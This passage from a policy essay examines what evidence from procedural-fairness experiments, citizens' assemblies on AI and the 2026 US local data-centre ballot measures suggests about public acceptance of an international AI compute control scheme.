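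The gains were largest in poor villages. The vote raised perceived fairness by about 12 points in a village poorer than nine-tenths of the sample and had no effect in one richer than nine-tenths, so the result may not apply to wealthy countries. The interviews took place before anyone knew which projects would receive money, so the villagers were judging a proposal, and Olken warns that their satisfaction might fade. The programme later funded fewer than a quarter of the projects.

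### Getting one's way compared with a fair procedure

Psychologists have long found that people who think a process was fair are more willing to accept its result. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, suspected that this is partly because people who get the result they wanted also tend to think the process was fair. Researchers using surveys can therefore mistake an effect of winning for an effect of the procedure.

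They ran 27 experiments in Sweden to separate the two, mostly with high school students. In 18 of them, which used written scenarios, participants said whether they wanted, for example, a ban on religious symbols in local schools. They then read that a referendum, the local council or expert administrators had decided for or against it. They rated how fair the process was and their willingness "to accept and comply with the decision", each on a seven-point scale. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes an average of about $290 to keep for a party or give to Doctors Without Borders, a medical charity, and randomly varied how each class decided.

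One of the written experiments, with 312 adults whom the researchers approached at Gothenburg's main station, shows how the calculation works. With answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, a referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285 compared with a decision by experts. Moving from the bottom of the fairness scale to the top went with 0.378 more acceptance. Multiplying the two gives the effect that passes through fairness, and adding the small remaining direct effect gives the total:

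Referendum instead of experts: 0.285 × 0.378 − 0.011 ≈ 0.097

Getting the preferred outcome also raised perceived fairness, by 0.196, and had a large direct effect on acceptance of 0.323:

Preferred outcome instead of the other: 0.196 × 0.378 + 0.323 ≈ 0.397

Winning therefore mattered about four times as much as having a referendum. The totals do not depend on the 0.378, which is less certain than the other figures because the researchers could randomise the procedure but not people's opinion of its fairness.

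Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome's effect as about twice as strong as the procedure's, but the gap in their estimates is wider. Fifteen of the experiments compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or representatives. The simple average effect on acceptance was 0.06 for the vote and 0.34 for getting the preferred outcome, and the vote's effect was distinguishable from zero in only six experiments. Acceptance rarely depended on whether experts or politicians decided.

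A further experiment tested the result on 1,001 adults from a randomly recruited national panel, using a live controversy about whether municipalities should be able to ban begging. Deciding by referendum instead of in the council raised acceptance by 0.024, which could be chance, while getting the preferred outcome raised it by 0.416. Since 0.024 is about 6% of 0.416, these results suggest that a council could gain roughly as much average acceptance by changing its proposal so that six more people in every hundred liked it. For a compute control scheme, this favours working on the text, for instance on exemptions for small users, before arguing about the approval procedure.

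In a classroom experiment with 210 students, the researchers sometimes intervened on behalf of the side that had lost the first vote and made the class vote again. Acceptance was 0.135 higher when they stayed neutral. This was the only clear effect on acceptance among the 12 experiments that varied the details of a procedure. The students voted again on the same choice, whereas governments that repeat a referendum usually change the terms first, as Denmark's did in 1993.

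### Losing after an assembly has advised

Winners tend to accept a decision however it was made, so Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, put every respondent on the losing side. They asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should replace most welfare benefits with a basic income of €200 a week for every adult, paid for by higher taxes. Each respondent then read that the decision had gone against their view. The researchers randomly varied whether parliament or a referendum had made the decision, and whether a citizens' assembly had come first. If there had been one, it had recommended either the final decision or the opposite.

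Respondents rated, from 0 to 10, how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision. The averages below are calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| Who decided, and what the assembly had advised | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, no assembly | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament, following an assembly | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Parliament, against an assembly's advice | 5.0 | 5.6 |
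| Referendum, no assembly | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum, in line with an assembly | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Referendum, against an assembly's advice | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Losers accepted a referendum result more readily than a parliamentary one, whatever the assembly had recommended. They accepted parliament's decision more readily when it followed the assembly's recommendation, but on average still slightly less than losers of a referendum held without an assembly. Adding an assembly before a referendum raised acceptance by a few tenths of a point at most, and that increase could be due to chance.

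Every respondent lost, so when parliament followed the assembly's advice, the assembly had also disagreed with the respondent. Its verdict may have persuaded some people that they were mistaken, or that fewer people shared their view than they had thought. Part of the gain from following the advice rather than rejecting it may therefore come from learning that a well-informed group disagreed, and not from seeing parliament respect the advice.

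Germann and colleagues expected involvement to matter more to people who had strong opinions or thought the subject important, but neither made a difference. The benefits of an assembly, and to a lesser extent those of a referendum, came mainly from people with little trust in politicians. That is encouraging for a government worried about backlash, since distrustful people are the most likely to resist. But they are also less likely to hear about the process, at least if they resemble the distrustful Swiss citizens who mostly stayed at home in 2018.

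On a common scale from 0 to 100, the Irish and Swedish results look like this:

| What changed | Who took part | Gain in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct vote instead of representatives (average of seven experiments) | Swedes, mostly students | 6 |
| Referendum instead of a local council | 1,001 Swedish adults | 2 |
| Referendum instead of parliament | 1,309 Irish adults, all losers | 12 |
| Assembly that the decision followed | The same Irish adults | 6 |
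| Assembly that the decision contradicted | The same Irish adults | 1 |
| Getting the preferred outcome | 1,001 Swedish adults | 42 |

The gain from a referendum is about five times as large in the Irish sample as in the Swedish national sample. Irish voters are used to settling contentious questions by referendum, whereas Swedes rarely vote in national ones. A basic income would also change nearly everyone's taxes, while a ban on begging would impose little on most people. A country with little experience of referendums should probably not expect a gain as large as Ireland's from a vote about compute.

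### When a government ignores the advice

When parliament rejected an assembly's advice, Irish respondents accepted the decision almost as much as when there had been no assembly, although the margin of error allows for a drop of up to about 0.4 points out of 10. The reaction was stronger in Belgium, where Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, asked 3,102 people to read about a decision on transport. Some read that the government had decided without an assembly, and others that it had consulted one and adopted all, some or none of its recommendations. Support was higher than without an assembly when the government adopted every recommendation, and lower when it adopted none.

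Both experiments found that an assembly helps if the government follows it. They differ on whether ignoring it does harm, which may be because they measured different things. Germann and colleagues asked whether people would accept the decision, while Van Dijk and Lefevere asked them to judge the decision maker, the process and the result together. People may well think less of a government that asks for advice and ignores it, yet still comply with the law. A difference in how disappointed respondents were is a less likely explanation, because everyone in the Irish experiment who read that parliament had rejected the advice also agreed with the assembly, and so had more reason than most to be angry.

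If people lost respect for the government, a compute control scheme could suffer even if they complied at first. Under Aarne and Petrie's chip design, the same government would have to sign new rules every few months, and people who thought it had used an assembly for show would have less reason to trust the next update.

Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD count of 55 cases. Governments carried out all of the assembly's recommendations in about 40% of them, some in about 50%, and none in about 10%. The French government carried out some of its climate convention's recommendations.

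A government that rejects advice can still explain why. In another Swedish survey experiment, Esaiasson tested how politicians can make a decision more acceptable. Listening to people and explaining the decision worked better than following majority opinion, provided people believed the politicians had paid attention. People who disliked the policy were reluctant to believe this, so the approach works least well on the people it is meant for.

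### How much power people would give an assembly

A government could avoid the problem by promising to obey the assembly, but most people do not want that. Bächtiger's *Empowered minipublics for democratic renewal* reports three identical experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland. They used conjoint analysis, in which respondents judge invented assemblies whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their judgments. Assemblies were moderately popular in all three countries, but respondents were very reluctant to give them binding power and wanted safeguards such as a large membership or a large majority behind each recommendation. Support for powerful assemblies was higher among people who distrusted politicians but trusted other citizens.

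Two German studies point to similar differences between people. Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022), in *Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'?*, examined how citizens disaffected with politics judge assemblies, and Germann and colleagues cite their work as evidence that support varies considerably between groups. *Where the grass is always greener* (2022) describes conjoint experiments with 231 students and then with 2,039 people representative of the German population. It argues that whether the public sees an assembly as legitimate depends on its design, its subject and how familiar people are with the idea of assemblies. Chips would be an unfamiliar subject, and in most countries assemblies themselves are unfamiliar.

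These experiments measure which designs people prefer in advance, not whether they accept a decision after losing, and the two can differ. An Irish respondent might oppose letting an assembly make the final decision but still accept a parliamentary decision more readily because an assembly had recommended it.

### Turnout and the size of the majority

Opponents of a result often dismiss it because the vote was close or turnout was low. Esaiasson and colleagues tested the effect of turnout on 194 students, who read that representatives elected with either high or low turnout had decided on religious symbols in schools. High turnout raised perceived fairness by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. It raised acceptance by 0.07, but the margin of error included zero. Getting the outcome they preferred raised students' acceptance by 0.42. The experiment varied turnout in an election rather than a referendum,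 where low turnout might matter more because opponents can stay away to discredit the result.

None of these experiments varied the size of the winning majority in a referendum, so they don't show whether someone on the losing side finds a 65% result harder to dispute than a 52% one. A larger majority raises average acceptance even if no individual loser feels any differently, because it leaves fewer losers. On the Swedish national estimate, a rise in the winning side from 52% to 65% would add 0.13 × 0.416, or about 0.05, to average acceptance. The preference for large majorities in Bächtiger's experiments suggests that people care about margins, but it concerns votes inside an assembly.

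A supermajority rule for a compute referendum would guarantee fewer losers if the scheme passed. But if most people voted for the scheme and it still failed, the losers would be the majority, as supporters of electoral reform were in British Columbia. The Irish and Swedish experiments did not include losers of this kind.

### From a questionnaire to a real defeat

The Swedish classroom experiments offer a rough check on whether imaginary decisions exaggerate the effect of losing. Two of the written experiments used the same choice between a party and a charity, but with imaginary money. Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance by 0.51 in one and 0.53 in the other, compared with an average of 0.21 across the nine experiments with real money. The two written experiments had only 57 and 65 participants, and the real classes discussed the choice for about twenty minutes before deciding,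 which may have made losing easier to accept. Even so, people who answer a questionnaire may overstate how unwilling they would be to live with a defeat. The classroom stakes were also small, about $14 a student, and losing a business or a research career to a permit rule would be quite different.

Written scenarios probably exaggerate the effect of procedures too, because the researchers draw attention to them. Both Germann and colleagues and Esaiasson and colleagues told participants about the alternative ways of deciding before revealing the one used. Real voters often never hear about the procedure. If an assembly helps only among people who know about it, and only about half of voters do, as in Ireland in 2024, the Irish gain of 6 points out of 100 shrinks to about 3.

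In the written experiments, participants also rated their acceptance minutes after learning the result. These ratings are a poor guide to whether an institution will survive for ten years, since acceptance could decline as the drawbacks become clear or grow as people get used to the rules. Esaiasson and colleagues suggest that fair procedures may build trust in the authorities over time, even if they do little for any single decision. They had no long-term data to test this, and the record of trust in the European Central Bank offers it little support.

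The participants were all European, except in Olken's villages and the American part of Bächtiger's work, and none of the decisions concerned AI. Most people know at once which result they prefer on religious symbols, begging or welfare. Many would have no firm preference about a limit on training runs, so the large effect of getting one's way might shrink, and the decision procedure might matter more by comparison. But the losers a government has to worry about are those who do have a preference.

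The likely losers from a compute control scheme are chip makers, AI developers and perhaps governments, and the experiments included none of them. Ordinary citizens can become more willing, on average, to accept a decision while a small, wealthy group prepares a lawsuit or moves its data centres abroad. A referendum could still restrain such a group if politicians became less willing to help it overturn a result that most voters thought was fair, but the experiments did not measure how politicians respond.

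## What publics have already decided about AI

Small groups of people, some chosen by lot, have already advised on how people should use AI and how it should behave. American voters have decided whether developers may build large data centres in their towns. None of them faced the question a compute control scheme would raise, but they dealt with real organisers, officials and companies, which most of the survey experiments leave out.

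### Forty people in Lausanne

In November 2025 EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland together with the University of Geneva. According to the final report, EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex. Of the 734 people who completed the organisers' questionnaire, 177 said they were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers then chose 40 of them by a lottery weighted to make the group resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views.

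Only 2.5% of the people invited volunteered, and a lottery among volunteers can correct only for traits the organisers set targets for. It worked fairly well for education, as 49% of the volunteers had a degree, compared with 38% of the final group. It did less for politics, where people who placed themselves at 8 or above on a left-right scale of 0 to 10 made up 11% of survey respondents but 8% of the assembly (three people). Interest in AI probably led many of the 177 to volunteer, but the targets did not include it.

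The members met over two weekends. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in panels chosen by lot, designed the process. On the first weekend the panel heard from two members of parliament and from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the AI Center, whose introduction covered the computing power and energy that AI needs. The members grouped their concerns into eight clusters, then cut these to five issues. On the last day they wrote proposals for each issue, some addressed to society and some to policymakers, and voted on which to keep.

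The 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and an independent body to audit ethical practice. The published wording does not mention limits on compute, permits for training or an international authority. The closest it comes is in the preamble, where the members ask for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions by themselves.

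In the survey of the wider public beforehand, 63% said they were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 70% wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly. The members had four days to cover the whole subject of AI, and they chose the issues themselves. They may have thought that Switzerland could do little about models trained elsewhere.

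The same survey asked who should be mainly responsible for governing AI. The Swiss government came first with 31%, and 27% did not know. Only 8% chose the European Union and 7% international organisations. An international compute scheme would therefore start with few supporters in Switzerland, though people can want their own government in charge and still want it to sign a treaty. The response rate was about 10%, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little about it.

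The convener also had a stake in the result. One proposal was for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example recipient. An EPFL professor had given the main introduction to the subject, and members' views of AI became more favourable on average during the assembly. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they did not feel steered. But a host can influence an assembly through its choice of speakers without anyone noticing or intending it. This would matter much more if a chip maker or an AI developer hosted an assembly on compute.

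No public authority had asked for the advice or promised to answer it. The organisers promised to publicise the proposals and look for ways to bring them into later debates. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes the report as a "compass for policymakers". The Irish assemblies had much more influence because their governments had promised to respond.

### Consultations that companies ran

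In 2023 Anthropic, an AI developer, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked a sample of Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements, and could add their own, on Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. Anthropic trained one small model on this list and another on principles its staff had written. The two did about equally well on tests of ability, and the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias. Anthropic kept its own constitution but later added a principle on disability rights that came from the exercise.

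Meta, which owns Facebook, has held several Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants in different countries read briefing material, discussed it in small online groups, and answered the same questions before and after. In one 2023 forum, they discussed how AI chatbots should behave, including how much they should resemble a person. Meta published the results and said they would inform its work, but it had not promised to follow them.

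In both cases the company chose the subject and decided what to do with the answers. Participants could say how a chatbot should talk to people, but the companies didn't ask them whether to build a more powerful model or who should be able to stop one. These exercises are evidence that ordinary people can give usable answers to questions about AI, but not that the public consents to whatever a company might later do or a government might do to the company.

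The Irish and UK governments have not yet convened national citizens' assemblies on AI, despite calls for them. An Irish assembly would probably have the most influence, because its recommendations could lead to a national vote.

### Forty results out of forty-one

Voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections. They chose to limit data centres in 40 of them, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a tracker published by a lobbying firm. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Voters also chose limits in six local votes earlier in the year.

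A Yes would have limited data centres in 28 of the 41 measures and allowed them in the other 13. Voters passed 27 of the 28 restrictive measures and rejected all 13 permissive ones. People who are unsure about a ballot question often vote No to keep things as they are, so the rejections alone might not show opposition to data centres, but the restrictive measures needed a Yes to pass. Voters evidently knew which answer would restrict data centres, and most chose it however the question was worded.

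The measures differed a good deal in what they did. Montminy sorts 50 that were on ballots in 2026 into four types:

| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bans and moratoriums | 24 | Ottawa, Kansas: no data centres above 25 megawatts for ten years |
| Advisory questions | 10 | Four townships in Madison County, Illinois: whether to permit data centres |
| Votes on one project | 9 | Wilmington, Ohio: four changes to zoning for particular plots |
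| Approval and zoning rules | 7 | Janesville, Wisconsin: a public vote before any project above $450 million on a named site |

Many of the bans cap electrical power, most often at 25 megawatts of peak demand. According to the National Law Review (2026), this line roughly separates what the public thinks of as a normal data centre from the very large "hyperscale" sites used for AI, though critics doubt whether it has a clear technical basis. Sunbury in Ohio passed its ban on large facilities with 79% of the vote, and Trenton passed a 25-megawatt cap with 80%, according to unofficial figures in WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

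Press accounts differ on how strict some of the measures are. Trapnell lists Granville, Upper Sandusky and Urbana among the Ohio communities that approved outright bans. But Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) places Granville and Upper Sandusky in a group whose proposals generally applied to data centres above 25 megawatts, and says Urbana's measure exempted certain facilities below 7.5 megawatts. Hubbard's ban covered new data centres of any size and passed with 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

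Moratoriums stop permits for a fixed period, usually 180 days or a year, while officials write rules. In April Maine's legislature passed a pause until November 2027 on permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more, but the governor, Janet Mills, vetoed it. Common Dreams lists eight Maine towns that then had their own measures to vote on in November, most of them temporary pauses.

A mandatory public vote leaves the decision on each project to residents. Janesville's measure requires such a vote for one site. Port Washington, also in Wisconsin, had already voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval for large tax districts, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The rule is neutral, since voters could approve every project, but the other results give developers little reason to expect that.

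### A ban that only voters can lift

Kansas lets residents propose a city ordinance by petition and take it to a vote if the city does not adopt it. A group called Ottawa United formed in May 2026 to oppose a data centre on a 300-acre site in Ottawa, Kansas. It collected enough signatures to propose a ten-year ban on data centres above 25 megawatts. The city commission did not act on the petition, so two residents sued, and a judge ordered the city to put the question on the November ballot (O'Shea Becker, *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*). The ban passed with 71.85% of the vote in the first count.

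By then the city had already ended its contract with the developer, which had not submitted the agreements it owed. Campaigners continued because another company might take its place. The city manager said afterwards that the result would rule Ottawa out for some developments, and that the city would look for others.

In Kansas, a city's elected officials cannot amend or repeal an ordinance adopted this way for ten years, but voters can do so at any time, according to the City of Edgerton's *City Response to Citizen-Led Petition*. The rule restrains only the officials, who might be tempted by a developer's offer, whereas most entrenchment makes a decision harder for everyone to reverse. In the chip scheme that Aarne and Petrie describe, officials abroad can renew the rules every three months, and a country's voters have no way to repeal them. A government could apply the Kansas rule to the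 domestic part of a compute scheme by letting officials run it but requiring a public vote to abolish it.

The Kansas rule also gives officials a reason to contest what a petition may cover. Residents can propose "legislative" ordinances, which set policy, but not "administrative" ones, which carry out existing policy. El Dorado argued that its residents' ban was administrative and lost in court in August. In Emporia, a judge also ordered the city to hold the vote, but the ordinance could not take effect while litigation continued, according to Techstrong.it (2026). Lawyers can easily make such arguments about a technical subject, and a petition to change a FLOP threshold could well count as administrative.

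### Where voters sided with the developer

Harwood, in North Dakota, was the one exception on 3 November. About 325 people voted against its measure and 105 for it, according to Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*, which relays reporting by Business Insider. Applied Digital was already building a $3 billion data centre in the town, which has fewer than a thousand residents. The measure would not have stopped that project, but it would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large projects in future. The No vote was therefore against extra procedure rather than for data centres.

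The mayor called the wording imprecise and said that some of the conditions would be a financial burden for a small town. One councillor feared that the company would respond by removing its site from the town's boundaries, and that the town would lose the tax revenue. Mike Swartz, who organised the petition, had gathered 91 signatures in three days and needed only 40. He said in The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour* (2026) that "even I would've voted no" with the wording the town put on the ballot. His side received only 14 more votes than it had signatures.

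On 1 December, Clarksville, Arkansas, voted on bonds for another data centre under construction, Serverfarm's $6.6 billion project. The city council had unanimously approved up to $55 billion in bonds, which Serverfarm must repay, and a 65% property tax cut for 30 years. Opponents had petitioned for a public vote. About 65% of some 1,006 voters backed the council, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). Roughly 350 people therefore voted No, fewer than the 425 signatures opponents had submitted for each of the two measures. Some signers may have changed their minds, not voted, or only wanted a public vote.

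Debra Hobbs, who had helped to organise the petition, thought Serverfarm's spending in the town had won votes. The company had given $150,000 to the local school district and opened an office in Clarksville. State representative Aaron Pilkington, who supported the project, said residents had changed their minds after talking to neighbours, the company and officials. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't distinguish between them from a single small vote.

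In both towns, construction had already started and residents could expect tax revenue, jobs or gifts from a building they could no longer prevent. Voters had decided 49 measures in 2026, including Clarksville's, and had favoured limits in 46. Two more, listed in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026), were still to come in early December. Hollis, in Maine, was to vote on 8 December on a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan, in North Dakota, on 15 December on a ban on data centres that need 25 megawatts or more, including several smaller ones that together need that much.

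### Campaign money and the different totals

The group Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 nationwide, according to Capital B, an American non-profit newsroom. This figure comes from one side, and it may mix spending on the local measures with spending on candidates, which is much larger. Elon Musk alone spent $474 million on the midterms, mostly to support Republicans and candidates who favour AI. Checking the ratio would require the companies' own accounts for each town, and there is no industry estimate to compare it with. In Harwood, Swartz paid for his campaign himself. The local campaigns won almost everywhere, and if the ratio is even roughly right, they did so with far less money.

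Companies can negotiate over a bill but have few opportunities to influence a citizens' initiative once its petition has qualified, according to MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures*. After the November results, the industry group Infrastructure for America announced a voluntary pledge to be transparent and avoid straining local power and water, as WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports.

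Published totals for the November votes range from "nearly 40" to 47, mostly because reporters counted different things. In Ohio, WOWO counts 18 communities and Trapnell counts 21 measures, and both are right because Wilmington held four votes. The best-known alternative to the total of 41 is 45, from the polling firm Redbud Consulting. Common Dreams used the firm's tracker and listed eight towns in Maine, while Montminy lists only four, which would account for the difference. According to Redbud's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), Maine does not report local questions centrally, so small towns there are easy to miss.

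McCauley's count of 47 covers the whole year up to 13 November, while WOWO relays a report of 47 measures that seems to refer to election day alone. The New Republic's headline, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), is the least accurate, since no state held a statewide vote, North Dakota's only measure that day failed, and many of the others were not bans. These discrepancies don't affect the main result, because 40 out of 41 and 44 out of 45 both round to 98%.

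### Questions that never reached the ballot

Of the 38 measures in a September count, 31 had qualified through residents' petitions and local governments had referred the other seven. The votes therefore took place mainly where opponents had already organised, and those towns were probably more hostile to data centres than the country as a whole. In a statewide poll by Ohio Northern University in October, 55% of adults opposed data centres in their communities and 57% supported legal restrictions and caps, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). As a rough comparison, the winning shares in the Ohio towns mentioned above were 77% to 80%.

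Officials or courts stopped some petitions. Ballotpedia reports that Independence, Missouri, refused a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre, and a judge agreed that the city's charter did not allow one. In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned against a data centre ordinance that they thought was too weak. The council repealed the ordinance instead of holding the vote, and the mayor said members could enact it again at their next meeting.

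The cost of collecting signatures is the main obstacle to a statewide vote. Harwood's petition needed 40 signatures, but a proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centres above 25 megawatts throughout Ohio needed 413,487 and missed the July deadline. Its backers now aim for November 2027. The poll and the results in every Ohio community that voted suggest that the proposal did not fail for lack of support.

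The same caution applies to California, where proposed initiatives would have created state commissions to oversee AI. Such a commission would resemble a compute authority much more than any zoning rule does, but none of these proposals reached the November 2026 ballot. Sponsors of a new state law must collect signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, or 8% for a constitutional amendment. In a state that large, campaigns usually have to pay people to collect them. The sponsors may only have lacked money or abandoned the attempt, so the failure is little evidence of whether Californians would want a commission.

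It is thus easier to get small, local questions onto the ballot. Forty residents could force a vote in Harwood on how the town approves buildings, but a town vote on who may train a frontier model would not be useful.

### From electricity bills to frontier AI

Ohio voters told WVXU's reporter that they worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials who kept projects secret. Elsewhere, conservative ranchers and farmers have joined environmental groups in opposing data centres over shared concerns about water and farmland (PBS, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*). The restrictions passed in both Republican and Democratic towns, by an average of 49 percentage points (Trish, 2026, *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*). The coalition is broader than that behind any compute scheme today, but its members share concerns about local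 effects rather than a position on AI. Angela Huffman, an organiser in Upper Sandusky, said she was not against AI or development in general. In Ottawa, Kim Conard said the aim was to limit the size of data centres, not to ban them all.

A rough calculation suggests that the 25-megawatt caps are too loose to serve as a first version of a compute scheme. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its server and cooling are included, so a site at the cap could run about 18,000 of them. That is more than a thousand times the 16-chip limit above which Scher and colleagues would require owners to move a cluster to a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the software uses 40% of that, the site would take less than two days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the size above which their draft treaty bans training runs. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the same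 cap would permit larger runs each year.

The caps constrain the largest sites, and MultiState expects a 25-megawatt limit to block some of the facilities that AI training needs. Developers can respond by spreading out. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest ones face delays. Splitting one gigawatt among 25-megawatt sites would take 40 of them. Going by Scher and colleagues' estimate, intelligence services could probably find sites of that size, but inspectors would have many more to visit. The campaigner who wrote Ottawa's ban favoured spreading data centres among neighbouring towns.

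Local and international rules could also conflict. An international scheme might concentrate chips in a few large facilities because these are easier to monitor. Towns that refused a company's data centre might also refuse a monitored one that used as much electricity and water. A national government might then have to overrule local voters to carry out a treaty meant to restrain the industry they had voted against.

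The votes have done the industry little harm so far. State laws often protect projects that already have approval, and WVXU expects such projects in Ohio to go ahead largely as planned. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans across the country have delayed only three developments, with a combined 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts should come online by 2027. Owners of existing data centres may even benefit. The National Law Review tells investors that facilities that already have approvals and power are becoming more valuable because new limits reduce competition. A cap on new training compute could help established AI developers in the same way.

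Voters in these towns also gave up little that they could see. A town that turns down a data centre loses some tax revenue and jobs, but its residents can still use the same AI services because the company will build elsewhere. A compute scheme that worked would slow or stop some AI products everywhere, including ones that voters like. In the Swiss survey, 62% were satisfied with the AI tools they used, and 56% expected AI to improve healthcare significantly. In Harwood and Clarksville, where refusing meant a more obvious loss, most people voted with the developer. It is not known how the wider public would weigh the loss of AI products against a risk that few of them have experienced.

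Opinion polls leave the same gap. In September, 72% of voters told Quinnipiac University they would oppose a data centre where they live, according to The Straits Times, and a Heatmap survey in August put opposition at 75%, according to The New Republic. These questions concern a building near home, and support for a treaty on AI training could be much higher or lower. Wording may matter even in polls about data centres. Trapnell cites a Bowling Green State University poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, while 57% supported legal restrictions and caps in the Ohio Northern poll the same month. Different pollsters ran the two surveys, so the comparison is only suggestive, but people may accept a temporary pause more easily than a permanent limit.

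Engadget reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. The poll combined the two subjects, so it is unclear how many of those voters were thinking about AI itself. Trish also advises caution with exit polls because of how pollsters conduct them.

Complaints about secrecy are the part of this record most likely to apply to a compute scheme, because they concern how officials approved the projects as well as the projects themselves. In Harwood, construction began 21 days after the announcement, and the mayor had signed a non-disclosure agreement with the developer. He defends this by saying that the neighbouring city of Fargo would otherwise have won the project. Many people in Clarksville did not know about their data centre until building began, despite several public meetings. In Piqua, Ohio, voters recalled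 three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a Meta data centre the year before. Councils had the legal power to make these decisions, as a legislature does when it ratifies a treaty, but they still met organised opposition.

A compute authority would have stronger reasons for secrecy than a town council, since its inspectors would see valuable code and perhaps military projects. It could still publish the limits and the number of permits it granted and refused, and announce the location of any new monitored site well before construction started. Residents near a site would probably ask the same questions about power and water that residents elsewhere have asked Meta and Serverfarm, and telling them that the facility made the world safer would not answer those questions.

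## Studies of money, persuasion and agenda control in each route

If the campaigners' figures are right, the side with far more money lost nearly all of the data centre votes, which conflicts with the common complaint that rich interests buy ballot measures. Researchers have studied that complaint for decades, mostly in California. They know much less about who can influence a citizens' assembly or a ratification vote, partly because nobody has to disclose the influence they gain by choosing a sympathetic expert.

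### Whether money wins ballot measures

The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber examined campaign finance records and surveyed interest groups in several American states for *The Populist Paradox* (1999). She concluded that business groups rarely pass a new law by spending heavily but often block one. Citizen groups with many members did better at passing laws. One explanation is that unsure voters tend to vote No, so opponents need only raise doubts.

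This became the usual view, but de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser (2011), in *Financing Direct Democracy*, argue that it confuses cause and effect, because supporters spend most when their measure is at risk of losing. Suppose one measure would win 65% of the vote without any campaign, and its confident backers spend $1 million. Another would get 44%, so its backers spend $20 million and lift it to 50%. Comparing only the spending and the results would suggest that spending in favour is useless, although the $20 million added six points.

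The three researchers used the kind of method that Eisenstadt and colleagues applied to general strikes, and counted only the part of spending that did not depend on a measure's chances of passing. They found that supporters' spending made Californian initiatives more likely to pass, and opponents' spending made them less likely to. By the same reasoning, the data centre results do not rule out an effect from the industry's money, because companies may have spent most where they expected to lose.

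If Gerber is right, AI companies could defeat a compute control scheme at the ballot box but would struggle to pass a weak one of their own. If the later study is right, they could do both. Most of this research concerns citizens' initiatives, in which governments play little part. In a referendum on a compute treaty, the government would probably be the main campaigner on one side. Nobody has good estimates for that case.

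Money seems to have the most influence over which proposals reach the ballot and does not reliably decide the results, according to New America's *The Economics of Direct Democracy*. California's proposed AI commissions never reached the ballot.

### How an industry wrote its own rule

In 2019 California's legislature was considering Assembly Bill 5, which set a test that would probably have made many drivers for ride and delivery apps employees. On 30 August, DoorDash, Lyft and Uber each put $30 million into campaign accounts to pay for a ballot measure if the legislature did not compromise. The governor signed the bill without an exemption in September, and the companies filed Proposition 22 in October, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 22, App-Based Drivers as Contractors and Labor Policies Initiative (2020)*. An industry that can afford to force a vote can use that power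 to bargain with legislators well before the vote, though here the bargaining failed.

The measure made the drivers independent contractors but promised them minimum earnings of 120% of the minimum wage, health subsidies for those who worked enough hours, and accident insurance. The earnings guarantee covered only the time between accepting a job and finishing it, so drivers earned nothing while they waited for the next one.

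Voters also had to consider what would happen if Proposition 22 failed. In August 2020 a judge ruled that Uber and Lyft had misclassified their drivers, and both companies said they might suspend service in the state. Twelve days before the election, an appeals court upheld the ruling and gave them 30 days to comply unless the measure passed.

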